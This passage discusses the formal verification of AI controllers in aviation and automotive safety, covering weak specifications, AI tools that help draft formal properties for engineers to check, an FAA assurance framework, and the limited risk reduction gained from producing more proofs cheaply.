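A specification can also be free of errors but too weak. "The network always outputs one of the five advisories" is true of every ACAS Xu network, so a proof of it would be worthless. *DafnyCert* (2026) addresses the strength of specifications for programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Someone still has to decide how strong a specification must be for a car on the road.

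AI systems can also help with that by reading a requirements document and proposing formal properties, or by pointing out that nobody has stated what happens when the car ahead brakes. Zheng and colleagues recommend using them as assistants whose suggestions engineers check. Among other things, engineers should confirm that each proposed specification can be satisfied, traces back to a system requirement and matches the system's observed behavior. Collins Aerospace (2026) lists unfamiliarity with property-specification languages among the barriers that keep engineers from using formal methods.

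In a 2026 report for the FAA on an AI system that helps align an aircraft with a runway, Paul, Prince and colleagues use a framework called Overarching Properties that separates these tasks. Its three questions are whether the developers defined the right behaviour, whether the product has that behaviour, and whether anything extra in the product could do harm. Making proofs easier to produce mainly helps answer the second question.

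Making proofs easier to produce does not increase the amount of risk each one can remove. If a property accounts for 4% of the risk, proving it removes at most that 4%. A developer who used to supply 1,000 robustness proofs may soon supply a million, but the assessor would learn little more about collisions.

Making proofs easier to produce is more valuable for small controllers, where system proofs have been rare partly because they take so much expert work. A developer could try several models of the car ahead, see which assumptions the proof needs, and redo everything after each design change. Measuring brakes on wet roads and running a car on a track will take as much work as before. Since the proofs take less effort, an assessor can reasonably ask for a short list of every theorem's assumptions in plain language, and use the time saved to compare that list with the vehicle.
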